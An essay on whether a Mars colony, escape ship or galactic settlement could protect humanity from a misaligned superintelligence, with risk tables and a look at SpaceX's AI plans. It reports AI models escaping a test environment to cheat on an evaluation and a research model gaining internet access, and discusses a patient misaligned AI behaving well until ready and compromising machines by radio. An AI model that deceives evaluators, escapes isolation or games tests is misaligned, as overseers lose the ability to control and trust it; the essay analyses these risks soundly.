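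The crew's best defence would be speed, since a pursuer can't catch a ship that is just as fast. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, argue that any reasonably sized spacefaring group could escape fairly easily at a significant fraction of light speed. But they assume that such a group can expand its manufacturing to use whatever resources it finds, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. People who had just lost Earth to a superintelligence probably wouldn't have such technology.

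Crewed ships would also be heavy. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimates that a ship needs roughly 100 tonnes for each person aboard, so 1,000 people would need about 100,000 tonnes, the weight of the largest aircraft carriers. The ship would also need fuel for braking, and the amount rises exponentially with speed. With the fission rocket in *Eternity in six hours*, a ship braking from 1 percent of light speed would set out only 1.3 times as heavy as it arrived. From 10 percent the ratio is about 12, and from 50 percent it is about a million. Antimatter would cut the last ratio to less than three, but nobody can make nearly enough of it.

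The crew could save weight by travelling as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could hold all the world's data along with a record of every brain in Britain. Nobody knows how to make such a record, and people disagree about whether a stored brain would count as a surviving person. The crew would also need a capable AI at their destination to build the machines they would run on.

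### Hiding

If the crew can't outrun the AI, they might still be able to hide from it. Sandberg concludes that when two technologically mature groups race from the same place, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it, so a weaker group may do best to leave early and in secret.

Once under way, the ship would be quite hard to see. All the energy its crew used would end up as heat, which they would have to radiate into space unless they threw matter overboard to carry it away. If each of the 1,000 people used 10 kilowatts, mostly for growing food under lamps, the ship would give off 10 million watts. From half a light year away, a telescope with a mirror of one square kilometre would catch about two photons of that heat a second, mixed in with the glow of everything else in the same direction. The crew could make the ship fainter by pointing the radiators away from the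 Sun. An AI that had turned Mercury into mirrors could build much bigger telescopes, but one that had only just taken over Earth might not find the ship.

Leaving unseen would be much harder. Accelerating 100,000 tonnes to 1 percent of light speed takes at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. Spread over a year, that would require about 14 trillion watts, more than humanity's present supply, and the exhaust would be obvious to anyone watching. Stopping would take a similar amount of energy.

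The AI would also have Earth's records. The thousands of people who designed, built and supplied the ship would have left behind contracts, messages and star charts. Even if the crew destroyed all of these, old telescope images of the launch would show the ship's direction and speed, which would be enough to work out roughly where it was.

The AI could also find the crew by searching the places they might stop. Only about a dozen stars lie within 10 light years of the Sun, and the ship would take 1,000 years to travel that distance. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a dominant group could prevent escapes by sending "police probes" everywhere in advance. Such probes could sit unnoticed until someone arrived. The crew could avoid them by never stopping at a star, but then they would have no sunlight and very little to mine.

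A reasonable guess for *d*, the chance that defences fail, is 0.8 for a ship that left in secret, compared with 0.9 for the Mars city. With the earlier guesses for the AI's motive and ability, *c* would fall from 0.69 to 0.61, a small improvement. The crew would be no safer than on Mars if the ship were about 20 percentage points more likely than the city to fail on its own, through a breakdown, disease or mutiny.

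### Spreading out to many stars

People could also try to survive by living in so many places that nothing could destroy them all. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* makes this case for any spacefaring species. A settlement at another star would survive a war between planets or a disaster involving the Sun, and a species spread across much of the galaxy would also survive exploding stars. The species would keep expanding as long as it founded new settlements faster than existing ones died out.

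The paper also considers berserkers, the science-fiction name for self-replicating machines that try to rid the galaxy of life. It argues that they would fail because colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have had millions of years to improve their technology before the machines arrived. If the berserkers adapted and won anyway, they would themselves be an intelligent civilization spanning the galaxy. That is a good answer for astronomers who want to know whether other galaxies contain anything to detect, but the berserkers would still have wiped out the species they attacked.

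The argument about distant colonies works only if people have already spread across the galaxy. The paper estimates that this spread would take between 100 million and a billion years at the speed of today's probes. A superintelligence that appeared this century would find people on one or two planets. At half the speed of light, it could cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years, and its technology could improve along the way.

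As with Earth and Mars, having more settlements helps much less if one attacker targets them all. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 65 percent. If the same AI attacked all ten with the same methods, that chance could stay close to 10 percent, because whatever defeated the first would probably defeat the others. Ord warns that disasters can be correlated in this way as long as settlements can affect one another.

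A species that was already widespread would have some advantages, though. News travels at the speed of light, so a settlement 1,000 light years away would hear of the disaster 1,000 years before an attack at half of light speed arrived. Against an attack at 99 percent of light speed, it would have only about ten years. The defenders could also threaten to destroy their own resources, which Sandberg thinks would make invasion irrational for anyone who only wanted those resources. The threat would not deter an AI that wanted to remove possible rivals.

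### The limit set by cosmic expansion

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits which galaxies any pursuer could reach. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies recede so fast that nothing leaving now could ever reach them. Ord puts this boundary at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, and on average three of them pass beyond it every year. People would be permanently safe from the AI if they could get to a galaxy that was already out of its reach when the AI set off.

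A short head start would gain people almost nothing. If people and the AI could both travel at practically the speed of light, and people left 50 years earlier, the region that only people could reach would be a shell 50 light years thick at the outer edge of the reachable universe, containing about 150 galaxies. By Ord's figures, getting there would take more than 100 billion years, over seven times the present age of the universe.

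A slower ship would have no hope of escape, because the farthest distance it can ever reach shrinks in proportion to its speed. At a steady 1 percent of light speed, people could get no farther than about 165 million light years, while a pursuer at 50 percent could reach more than 8 billion. The crew would need a head start of roughly 70 billion years for any of the ship's destinations to be beyond the pursuer's reach.

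Nearer galaxies offer no protection of this kind. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so the expansion of the universe will never put one part of it out of reach of another. Ord calculates that the group will lose contact with all other galaxies in about 150 billion years, after which a disaster elsewhere could not spread to it. These figures depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it doesn't, a pursuer might eventually be able to reach any galaxy.

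## Could a colony be independent of Earth's machines, and in time?

On 25 July 2026, Musk replied on X to a critic who thought he had overlooked that Earth's dangers could reach Mars. He wrote that he had "always known" this, but that the difficulty of the journey reduces the risk. Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), a post by a company that sells Tesla accessories, lists six-month trips and 26-month gaps between launch windows as the obstacles. These would delay anything that left Earth after a disaster, but not an AI that was already running the colony's robots. Under current plans, AI would be working on Mars before the first settler landed.

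The earlier estimate of 0.69 for *c*, the chance that the colony dies along with Earth, assumed that the AI would have to cross from Earth and that the colonists could shut off their radios. If the AI's software already ran the city's machines, *a* (its ability to reach the colony) would be 1, and *d* (the chance that the defences fail) might be 0.99. That would raise *c* to about 0.77 and reduce the share of extinction risk from a misaligned superintelligence that the city removes from 31 percent to about 23 percent.

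### Robots ahead of people

Musk said in March 2025 that Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. According to Reuters' *Starship, carrying Tesla's bot, set for Mars by end-2026* (2025), he thought people might land as early as 2029, though 2031 was more likely. Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* reports that by August he had postponed the first uncrewed flights to "~3.5 years" away, with people on the next flight two years later.

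No Starship left for Mars in the launch window at the end of 2026. In December, Musk told the podcaster Tim Pool that he hoped for a Mars landing in five to six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). That fits a departure in early 2031. RIA Novosti's *Маск пообещал, что SpaceX посадит на Марс непилотируемый корабль* (2026) explains that the flight would carry no crew because SpaceX must first make sure the landing system works. The expected date of the first landing had slipped by about five years in 21 months.

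The idea of sending robots first persists, although the original dates no longer hold. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, said in July 2026 that "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up" (quoted in Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*). The fan site Not a Tesla App expects a fleet of Optimus robots to assemble shelters on Mars and to become more capable after they arrive, as Tesla's cars did after people bought them. But SpaceX's own web page, *Mars & Beyond*, assigns landing sites, power and habitats to the first human explorers, so it isn't settled how much the robots would do alone.

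Sending robots first makes sense, since a failed landing would kill nobody and the robots could have power and oxygen ready before anyone needed them. But the first settlers would then move into rooms that machines had built and breathe air that machines supplied.

Cantrell expects satellites to do the computing for all the robots, so that each one doesn't need a powerful AI on board. That could work on the Moon, where a radio signal from Earth arrives in little more than a second. On Mars, a robot that tripped and asked Earth for help would wait between 6 and 44 minutes for an answer. Robots there would need their AI close by, either on board or in a local data centre. The city would then depend less on Earth in one way, because its robots could work without a link to it. But there would also be a capable AI on Mars, which would keep running if the colonists switched off the radio.

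The AI running a colony's robots need not be a superintelligence. If SpaceX sent robots in the 2030s and never changed their software, the robots might be no worse than dated and clumsy after a superintelligence took over Earth. The danger grows if the robots keep receiving newer AI models, which struggling colonists would badly want.

### Rockets and AI in one company

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026). The combined company was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. In July xAI was renamed SpaceXAI (Pulse 2.0, 2026). Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, passing that of Starlink, the satellite internet business. SpaceX now calls its AI segment "Super Intelligence", according to Jewett (2026)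 in *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX*.

In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX was already putting more capital spending into AI ($7.7 billion) than into its rocket segment (about $1.1 billion). The Space Review identified data centres in orbit, not Mars, as the company's near-term reason for selling shares to the public.

Musk sees no conflict between selling AI and settling Mars. In the memo announcing the merger, he wrote that data centres in space would "fund and enable self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the Mars city will depend on AI for money as well as labour. SpaceX could sell AI on Earth and send only simple machines to Mars, but building the city without AI, its main product, would cost more.

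In a February 2026 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe president John Collison, Musk predicted that in five years SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity into orbit every year than the cumulative total on Earth. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports that Musk estimates this would take about 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX made a record 165 launches in 2025.

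Musk also said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) replied "No" and cited a prediction market that gave the claim a 19 percent chance.

SpaceX has made some progress since. Starship reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink satellites, and in November the launch tower caught a ship returning from orbit (Kennedy, 2026, *Is Starmind Realistic?*). The US communications regulator has licensed a network of one million AI satellites called Starmind (Heffernan, 2026, *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*). But in October, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported that Starship still lacked "major capabilities" it needs for the Moon and Mars. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

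Five years looks far too short. Musk wants to launch several hundred gigawatts of computing a year. SpaceX calculates in the prospectus that even 100 gigawatts a year would mean lifting about a million tonnes to orbit annually. That is about 135 times the roughly 7,400 tonnes it had lifted in its entire history by March 2026.

But even a small part of the plan would matter to people on Mars. If the AI made the mistake of killing the workers who run Earth's power stations, the loss of power might otherwise save the colony, but satellites with their own solar panels would keep running. They would wear out within several years, which might still be long enough for the AI to restart its factories.

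### What separation would require

To keep out a hostile AI that controlled Earth, a Mars city would need:

- no data link to Earth that its computers trust
- chips and software made on Mars
- robots that take no updates from Earth
- enough people and industry to live without resupply

A misaligned AI on Earth could attack the colony by radio, and a patient one would probably stay friendly until it was ready. The colonists would therefore have to refuse software fixes, remote diagnosis and engineering advice while people on Earth still seemed willing to help. They would need their own specialists in every field where they had relied on Earth's, and someone on Mars to train replacements. Hardware that passes data in only one direction already exists, so the colony could at least send reports to Earth without receiving anything back.

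Isolation is hard to maintain, even for experts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. It is somewhat reassuring that the company noticed and stopped, but a million colonists would have to keep up the same discipline for generations.

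Even without a link to Earth, the colonists would be running programs they had brought from there, and reading the source code wouldn't be enough to show that those programs were safe. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The doctored compiler adds the back door to other programs and to every new version of itself, while the source code stays clean. To rule this out, the colonists would have to rebuild their tools from a program small enough to check by hand. That would occupy skilled people for years when they were also needed to build the city.

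Chips would probably be the hardest item on the list to make. The most advanced chip-printing machines weigh about 150 tonnes each and need parts from thousands of suppliers. SpaceX's website lists cargo delivery to Mars at $100 million a tonne, so shipping one machine would cost $15 billion, and a factory needs many other machines too. Even on Earth, Musk is struggling to get enough chips. SpaceX, Tesla and Intel are working on a vast plant called Terafab, but by thezvi's account, Musk admitted to Patel that he doesn't know how to build one, and he is even more worried about the supply of memory.

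Giving up advanced chips for anything vital would be easier. The 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple II, has about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have traced its whole circuit from photographs. A chip like that can control valves and pumps. Colonists who used only such chips for their air and water could inspect them, and might eventually make them. But these chips couldn't run a humanoid robot, which would need chips with billions of transistors that nobody can check by eye.

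The colonists could stockpile processors, ideally ones made before any AI could tamper with the factories. A million processors at 10 grams each would weigh 10 tonnes and cost $1 billion to ship, which is cheap by the standards of this project. The stock would eventually run out, so stockpiling would only postpone the need for a factory, perhaps by decades.

Robots that took no updates would stay about as capable as they were on landing day. SpaceX could then no longer send the hardware now and improve the software later, an advantage that Not a Tesla App describes. If the colonists trained their own AI to make up for this, they could create a misaligned superintelligence themselves, and distance from Earth would not protect them from it.

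As a compromise, the colony could accept only updates that carry a valid digital signature. The developer signs the update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. These signatures rely on cryptography, and on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and a Mars city could use them from the start.

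But a signature proves only who sent an update. An AI that had taken over the company holding the key could sign any update, and every robot on Mars would accept it as genuine, however strong the cryptography.

The size of the city is another obstacle. Besides a million people, SpaceX expects to deliver millions of tonnes of cargo, using several thousand Starships and more than ten launches a day. At the company's present price, delivering one million tonnes would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output, so the plan depends on an enormous fall in price. SpaceX also warns investors in its prospectus that energy production and manufacturing on Mars "do not exist today". Each of the other requirements would add to the total, because experts, chip workers and people doing jobs that robots might have done all need housing and air.

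The city couldn't meet these requirements while it was growing, either. Until it could make everything it needed, ships from Earth would bring more machines with Earth's chips and software at each launch window. The colonists could stop accepting shipments only after the last essential delivery, and they would still have to check or replace the machines they already had.

### Which would come first?

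In February 2026, Musk moved SpaceX's near-term priority from Mars to the Moon. According to Kommersant, he thought a city on the Moon might take less than 10 years and one on Mars more than 20. That same month he told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in "five or six years", and he gave The Economist about the same figure in July. By his estimates, superintelligence would arrive roughly 15 years before a Mars city was ready. The astronomer Michael Garrett has made a similar comparison for civilizations in general.

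thezvi writes that a timeline from Musk "means nothing". That may be too harsh, but the errors so far would mostly widen the gap. His Mars dates keep slipping, and other people's AI forecasts have tended to be too slow. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that experts had expected too little progress, and that only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Good forecasts over 18 months don't guarantee good ones about superintelligence, of course.

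Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported this in *'Sock puppets'*, along with Geoffrey Hinton's view that superintelligence is closer than people expected. On Musk's latest dates, no Starship will have landed on Mars by the end of those three years.

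Others doubt the change will be so quick. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving fast but think people and organizations will limit the pace of the effects. They don't assume that automated AI research ends in superintelligence. Musk may also have a slower timetable than his February remark suggests. According to a December headline on RIA Novosti's site, he predicted billions of robots and a super-intelligent AI in 10 to 15 years, which would still be before his Mars city.

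These forecasts are too far apart to average, but the effect of a given chance per year is easy to calculate. If superintelligence has a chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* at 10 percent and *n* at 20, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The last column of the table uses Musk's 2017 estimate of at least 40 years from the first ship. If that ship leaves in 2031, the wait from now is at least about 45 years.

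| Chance of superintelligence each year | Chance of none in 20 years | Chance of none in 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 40% |
| 5% | 36% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.004% |

For the city to have even odds of coming first in 20 years, the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving would have to be below about 3.4 percent. If Musk's five years is his median guess, the yearly chance is about 13 percent and the city comes first about one time in 16.

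Assuming the same chance of superintelligence every year is probably too pessimistic about the city, because each year without superintelligence is some evidence that it is hard to build. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be close, with a 19 percent chance each year, or far off, with a 1 percent chance each year. The chance that it arrives in the first year is still 10 percent, but the chance that it doesn't arrive within 20 years rises from 12 percent to about 42 percent. So a Mars city makes most sense as a bet that AI progress is about to get much harder.

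A fully separate city would remove about 31 percent of the extinction risk from a misaligned superintelligence, but only if people finished it before the superintelligence arrived. The expected reduction falls to about 4 percent if the chance of finishing in time is 12 percent, or about 13 percent if the chance is 42 percent.

Separation could do more harm than good because it also delays the city. At a 10 percent yearly chance, raising the city's benefit from 23 percent to 31 percent justifies a delay of only about three years, compared with about 15 years at a 2 percent chance. These figures assume that even a fully separate city's defences fail nine times in ten. If separation cut that to five in ten, it would justify a delay of about nine years at the 10 percent rate. SpaceX therefore has no strong reason to isolate its first bases unless isolation works much better than seems likely.

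Building on the Moon would save time. At the same 10 percent rate, a lunar city ready in 10 years would have about a 35 percent chance of coming before superintelligence. But while Musk has promised a city by then, he hasn't promised that it would be self-sustaining. The Moon is also much easier to attack than Mars. By Basenor's figures, the trip takes two days and there is a launch opportunity every 10 days. Musk also wants to make AI satellites on the Moon, so the settlers could end up living beside one of the AI's main factories.

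### If AI speeds up the settlement

SpaceX argues in the prospectus that AI will speed up its mission, and many people who want to settle Mars would reject a timetable that ignores this. AI could design better rockets, find ways to make fuel and medicine from local materials, and run robots that build more robots. If AI cut the wait from 20 years to 10, the chance of finishing before superintelligence would rise from 12 percent to 35 percent.

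An AI able to halve the time needed to build a city would probably speed up AI research too. If the yearly chance of superintelligence doubled to 20 percent while the building time fell to 10 years, the city would have about an 11 percent chance of being finished first, which is no better than before. AI improves the city's chances only if it speeds up construction more than AI research, and at present it is much better at software than at construction.

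It also couldn't make launch windows more frequent, because their timing depends on the planets' orbits. A city finished in 2046 would have about seven windows after the first landing, and moving a million people in that time would take about 1,400 passenger ships in each. A city finished by the end of 2036 would have two windows and need 5,000 ships in each.

AI could get around this by reducing the number of people the city needs. Ten thousand settlers with a million robots might live without resupply long before a million settlers could. But the robots would then do nearly all the work of keeping the settlers alive, and there would be too few settlers to take over if they had to switch the robots off.

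The colonists could limit this by accepting only help they can check. If an AI on Earth suggests a new alloy, they can test a sample and use the recipe without running any of the AI's code. Control software for a million robots is the kind of help that would save the most time, but it is much harder to check.

Musk doesn't appear to want this kind of separation. He doesn't expect humans to stay in control, but he told Patel that people can try to give AI the right values. He thinks Grok, SpaceX's AI model, "would care about expanding human civilization", as quoted by thezvi. The colonists will have no reason to hide from Grok if he succeeds, but if he fails, the same AI will probably run the machines that make their air on Mars.

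## Which AI disasters a Mars colony might survive

A self-sustaining Mars colony would probably survive several kinds of AI disaster, such as an engineered plague or a nuclear war started by an automated defence system. It would offer much less protection against an AI that had a reason to expand and was still running after civilisation on Earth had collapsed. The colony's value as a refuge therefore depends on how much of the total risk comes from each kind of disaster.

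### Musk's defence of distance

Musk conceded in a reply to a critic on 25 July 2026 that dangers from Earth "will also pose dangers to Mars", adding, "Obviously so." But he also claimed that the difficulty of the journey lowers the risk, according to the website Basenor, which paraphrases this claim rather than quoting it and doesn't name the critic. Basenor itself added the explanation that launch windows would delay a rogue AI.

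Musk made the case in another post, quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Won't 'Forget' About Mars* (2026). His clearest example was a deadly pandemic, since the six-month trip creates "an automatic 6 month quarantine". He also thought people could "potentially" stop a computer virus or an AI attack because Mars is about 4 to 20 light-minutes away.

The quarantine argument is good, and a little stronger than he made it, because ships leave only around launch windows. Suppose a disease spreads unnoticed for two months, and ships leave for Mars during one month in every 26. An outbreak that starts at a random time then has only about a 12 percent chance of spreading unnoticed while ships are leaving. Even then, the disease would have to stay hidden through six months in a crowded cabin. HIV can stay hidden that long, but very few infections that kill quickly can.

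The light-delay argument is much weaker, because a warning travels no faster than the attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. A Mars city using the same service would have received both the update and the withdrawal up to 22 minutes late, so it would still have been exposed for 78 minutes. The city could have avoided the problem by holding every update for a day before installing it, but businesses on Earth could have done the same.

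Light delay slows down an intruder who has to work by trial and error. Each reply takes 6 to 44 minutes, so an attack that needed 200 such steps would take between 20 hours and six days, which gives people time to notice. But an AI could avoid the delay by sending a program that does the trial and error on Mars. Holding messages for a day, or a year, doesn't help against an AI willing to behave well for longer than that.

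In his other post of 25 July, Musk wrote that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels and the fall of Rome had convinced him that consciousness must extend beyond Earth "to avoid a potentially infinite dark age". In the novels, a remote colony of scholars preserves knowledge while a galactic empire collapses, so that the dark age will last 1,000 years instead of 30,000. This is a reasonable model for a disaster in which civilization fails and nobody hunts the survivors. It is less encouraging about adversaries, because in the second book the colony falls to the Mule, a conqueror who can control people's emotions and whom the colony's founder did not foresee.

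### Garrett's case for several planets

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) makes a more general argument for spreading out. It starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of aliens. One possible answer is a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly every civilization from spreading. Garrett proposes that this barrier is AI. Civilizations develop it before they can settle a second planet, and it then destroys them.

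He tests this with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins, and then by *L*, the number of years a civilization keeps transmitting. With Garrett's optimistic values, everything except *L* comes to about 0.01, so the number of civilizations is

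*N* = 0.01 × *L*.

If AI usually ends a civilization within 100 to 200 years, *N* is one or two, and it is no surprise that surveys have found nothing.

But the silence is weak evidence for this. Garrett assumes a combined value of about 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology, and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the right value is one in a million, *N* would be only 0.1 even if civilizations lasted a million years. The galaxy would then be silent whether or not AI was dangerous.

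Garrett's argument about Mars doesn't depend on aliens, though. He points out that people and AI share the same limited space in the usual AI disaster scenarios. If people live on several worlds, one can fall while the others survive and learn from what went wrong. He adds that people could test advanced AI at distant, isolated outposts without immediately putting all of humanity at risk.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the AI stays where people built it. Garrett writes that a machine civilization would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy. That is a problem both for Mars as a refuge and for his claim that AI is the great filter. If AI usually killed its makers and then expanded, the galaxy should contain many machine civilizations, and our failure to detect any would be as puzzling as before. His explanation works best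 if the AI usually perishes along with its makers, and his conclusion mentions the demise of both.

If the silence is evidence for any kind of AI disaster, it favours the kind that ends on its own, which a colony on another planet would have a good chance of surviving. Garrett doesn't draw this hopeful conclusion, and it deserves little weight. An AI expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first sign of it, so astronomers would be unlikely to see one before it reached us.

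Another difficulty with testing AI on other planets is that a test is useful only if people act on the result. If a powerful model behaves perfectly at an outpost for ten years, engineers will want to use it on Earth, which is what a patient misaligned AI would be waiting for. If it behaves badly, they will have learned something, but they will also have a hostile AI on a planet full of raw material, with very few people to stop it. Distance would at least give Earth more time to respond than it would have after an escape from a laboratory in California. Software isolation alone has already failed on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment to cheat on an evaluation, according to Fortune.

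Garrett also thinks humanity is much closer to superintelligence than to living on several planets, so the outposts would probably come too late for anyone to test the first superintelligence there.

### Six kinds of disaster

In an engineered pandemic, the colony's link to Earth would be an advantage. Scientists on Earth could radio the pathogen's genome to Mars before they died, and the colonists could design a vaccine before anyone returned to Earth. This is fairly realistic, since Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. A colony that refused all data from Earth as a precaution against AI would have to study the disease from scratch, probably by sending people to Earth to be infected. The main danger would still be deliberate attackers, who could target Mars as well.

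The colony would probably also survive a war that AI started or accelerated. Garrett worries that automated decisions could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, but a war that lasted only an afternoon would end before anyone could launch a weapon at Mars. Weapons already on Mars could still be fired by radio from Earth, so the colonists would be much safer if they refused to host any.

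Extinction requires killing everyone, however, and hardly any nuclear war would do that. The Economist made this objection to Musk years ago. Anders Sandberg replied on Practical Ethics that a disaster short of extinction could still leave the survivors much more vulnerable to the next one. On this view, a Mars colony would be useful after a war mostly because it could send help, and it would shorten the recovery more often than it would save the species.

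A Mars colony is less likely than Earth to survive a collapse of infrastructure. An AI system might shut down power grids and payment networks across Earth, through sabotage or by mistake. Billions of people could die, but many farmers and fishermen would survive. A similar failure on Mars would kill everyone there. If both planets ran the same control software, the disaster could easily wipe out the colony and leave survivors on Earth.

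An AI might also destroy itself along with Earth's civilization, for instance by killing the people who kept its power stations running. Two AIs could do the same by fighting until neither had any working factories. A colony with its own software would have an excellent chance of surviving either disaster. But if its robots relied on the same AI, the colony might lose them when the AI failed, or find that the copy on Mars was just as hostile. Some danger would remain even after the machines on Earth stopped, because returning colonists might restart the AI when they tried to use the equipment in its data centres.

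A lasting dictatorship would not kill the colonists, but they might lose their freedom. With AI to watch everyone and machines to enforce its orders, a regime on Earth might no longer need loyal soldiers or fear the death of its leader. Once the colony could live without supplies from Earth, the regime would have to use threats or invasion to control it, and might well do so rather than let a free rival grow. A colony government that controlled the air supply could also become a tyranny unusually easily.

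The remaining case is a superintelligence that expands because it wants as much as possible of something. By the earlier guesses, the chance that such an AI has a harmful motive is 0.99. The chance that the colony dies along with Earth, *c*, would then be about 0.98 if the AI's software already ran the city's machines, and about 0.87 if the city were completely separated from Earth's software. Both figures are higher than the earlier averages of 0.77 and 0.69 because those averages included AIs with no reason to go to Mars.

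### Adding up the insurance value

The total value of the insurance is a sum over the different disasters. For each one, let *p* be the chance that it ends humanity's future on Earth. The colony outlives it with probability 1 − *c*. If *s* is the chance that the city is self-sustaining in time, the total risk falls by

*s* × [*p*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *c*₂) + …].

Nobody has good estimates of the *p*s. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, would say only that the odds of human extinction are "not zero" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's 10 to 20 percent doesn't always refer to extinction. In Riyadh in October 2024, he gave it as the chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), which could mean anything from a dictatorship to the death of everyone. A single probability for all these outcomes can't show whether Mars would help, because a colony would protect people from some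 disasters much more than from others.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that the Mars city uses the same AI as Earth, as SpaceX's plans suggest. The fourth row also covers superintelligences that destroy Earth and then stop or ignore Mars.

| Disaster | Chance that it ends humanity's future on Earth | Chance that the colony outlives it | Risk removed, in percentage points |
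|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 80% | 0.80 |
| AI-driven war | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Collapse of infrastructure | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| AI that destroys itself or stays on Earth | 3% | 50% | 1.50 |
| Lasting dictatorship | 2% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Superintelligence that expands | 10% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Total | 16.3% | – | 3.03 |

The expanding superintelligence accounts for about 61 percent of the danger but only 7 percent of the benefit of a Mars colony. The pandemic is a tenth as likely but contributes four times as much to that benefit. Musk could therefore be right that Mars is worthwhile insurance, but wrong to recommend it as protection against an expanding superintelligence, the AI disaster that people fear most.

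The fourth row contributes about half of the total benefit but has the least evidence behind it. If only 1 percent of the risk were of this kind, the total would fall from about 3 points to 2. Ord's view that the danger from AI is almost completely correlated between planets seems about right for the last row, but too strong for AI disasters in general.

Separating the city from Earth's software would raise the last row from 0.2 to about 1.3. This proportionally large gain depends almost entirely on the guess that the colony's defences would hold one time in ten. If they would hold only one time in a hundred, separation would add hardly anything.

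All of this is multiplied by *s*, which is probably well below one. Musk himself sets a demanding condition in a video that Firstpost quotes: "You're not multiplanetary until the planet can grow by itself." Growing by itself includes having children, and Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* describes human reproduction on another planet as an untested assumption. Gravity on Mars is 38 percent of Earth's, and no mammal has gone through pregnancy and childhood in similar gravity. If humans can't bear and raise children there, a city of a million people would last one lifetime without new arrivals.

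The schedule lowers *s* further. Musk said in July 2026 that people would land in roughly five to seven years, while NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, thought 10 to 15 years was more likely, according to Benzinga. A landing would also be only the start of building a city. If *s* is 0.2, the benefit shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 0.6, and the total risk falls from 16.3 percent to 15.7.

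The value of *s* should differ between disasters, because some leave the city more time to prepare. Under the earlier estimate, the city has a 12 percent chance of being ready before superintelligence. If the pandemic risk is spread over a century, the city might have a 50 percent chance of being ready for it. The pandemic row would then contribute 0.4 points and the expanding superintelligence about 0.024, a ratio of 17 to 1. This somewhat overstates the benefit of a Mars city, because a superintelligence that came first could kill everyone or make pandemics easy to stop, and later pandemics would then no longer matter.

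### Cheaper refuges on Earth

Some of this protection is available without leaving Earth. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked when a purpose-built shelter would make the difference between extinction and recovery. The disaster would have to kill everyone outside but leave the people inside alive and able to rebuild. He thought few scenarios met these conditions, partly because the world already has government bunkers, submarine crews and isolated peoples. The same conditions apply to a Mars colony, and wars and infrastructure failures are the least likely to meet them.

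Island nations could also serve as refuges from an extreme pandemic. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked them for this purpose in 2019, and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. These countries could close their borders within days. Between them they already have farms, universities and millions of people, and unlike a Mars colony, they don't have to make their own air.

Rebuilding would also be easier on Earth. Xataka On notes that Earth's soil would still contain organic matter after an asteroid impact or a nuclear winter, whereas Martian soil contains toxic salts called perchlorates. One commenter on Sandberg's post makes a similar point about Antarctica, where nobody has yet built even an economically self-supporting colony. Antarctica has breathable air and is a few hours by plane from Chile, so it would be a sensible place to practise building one.

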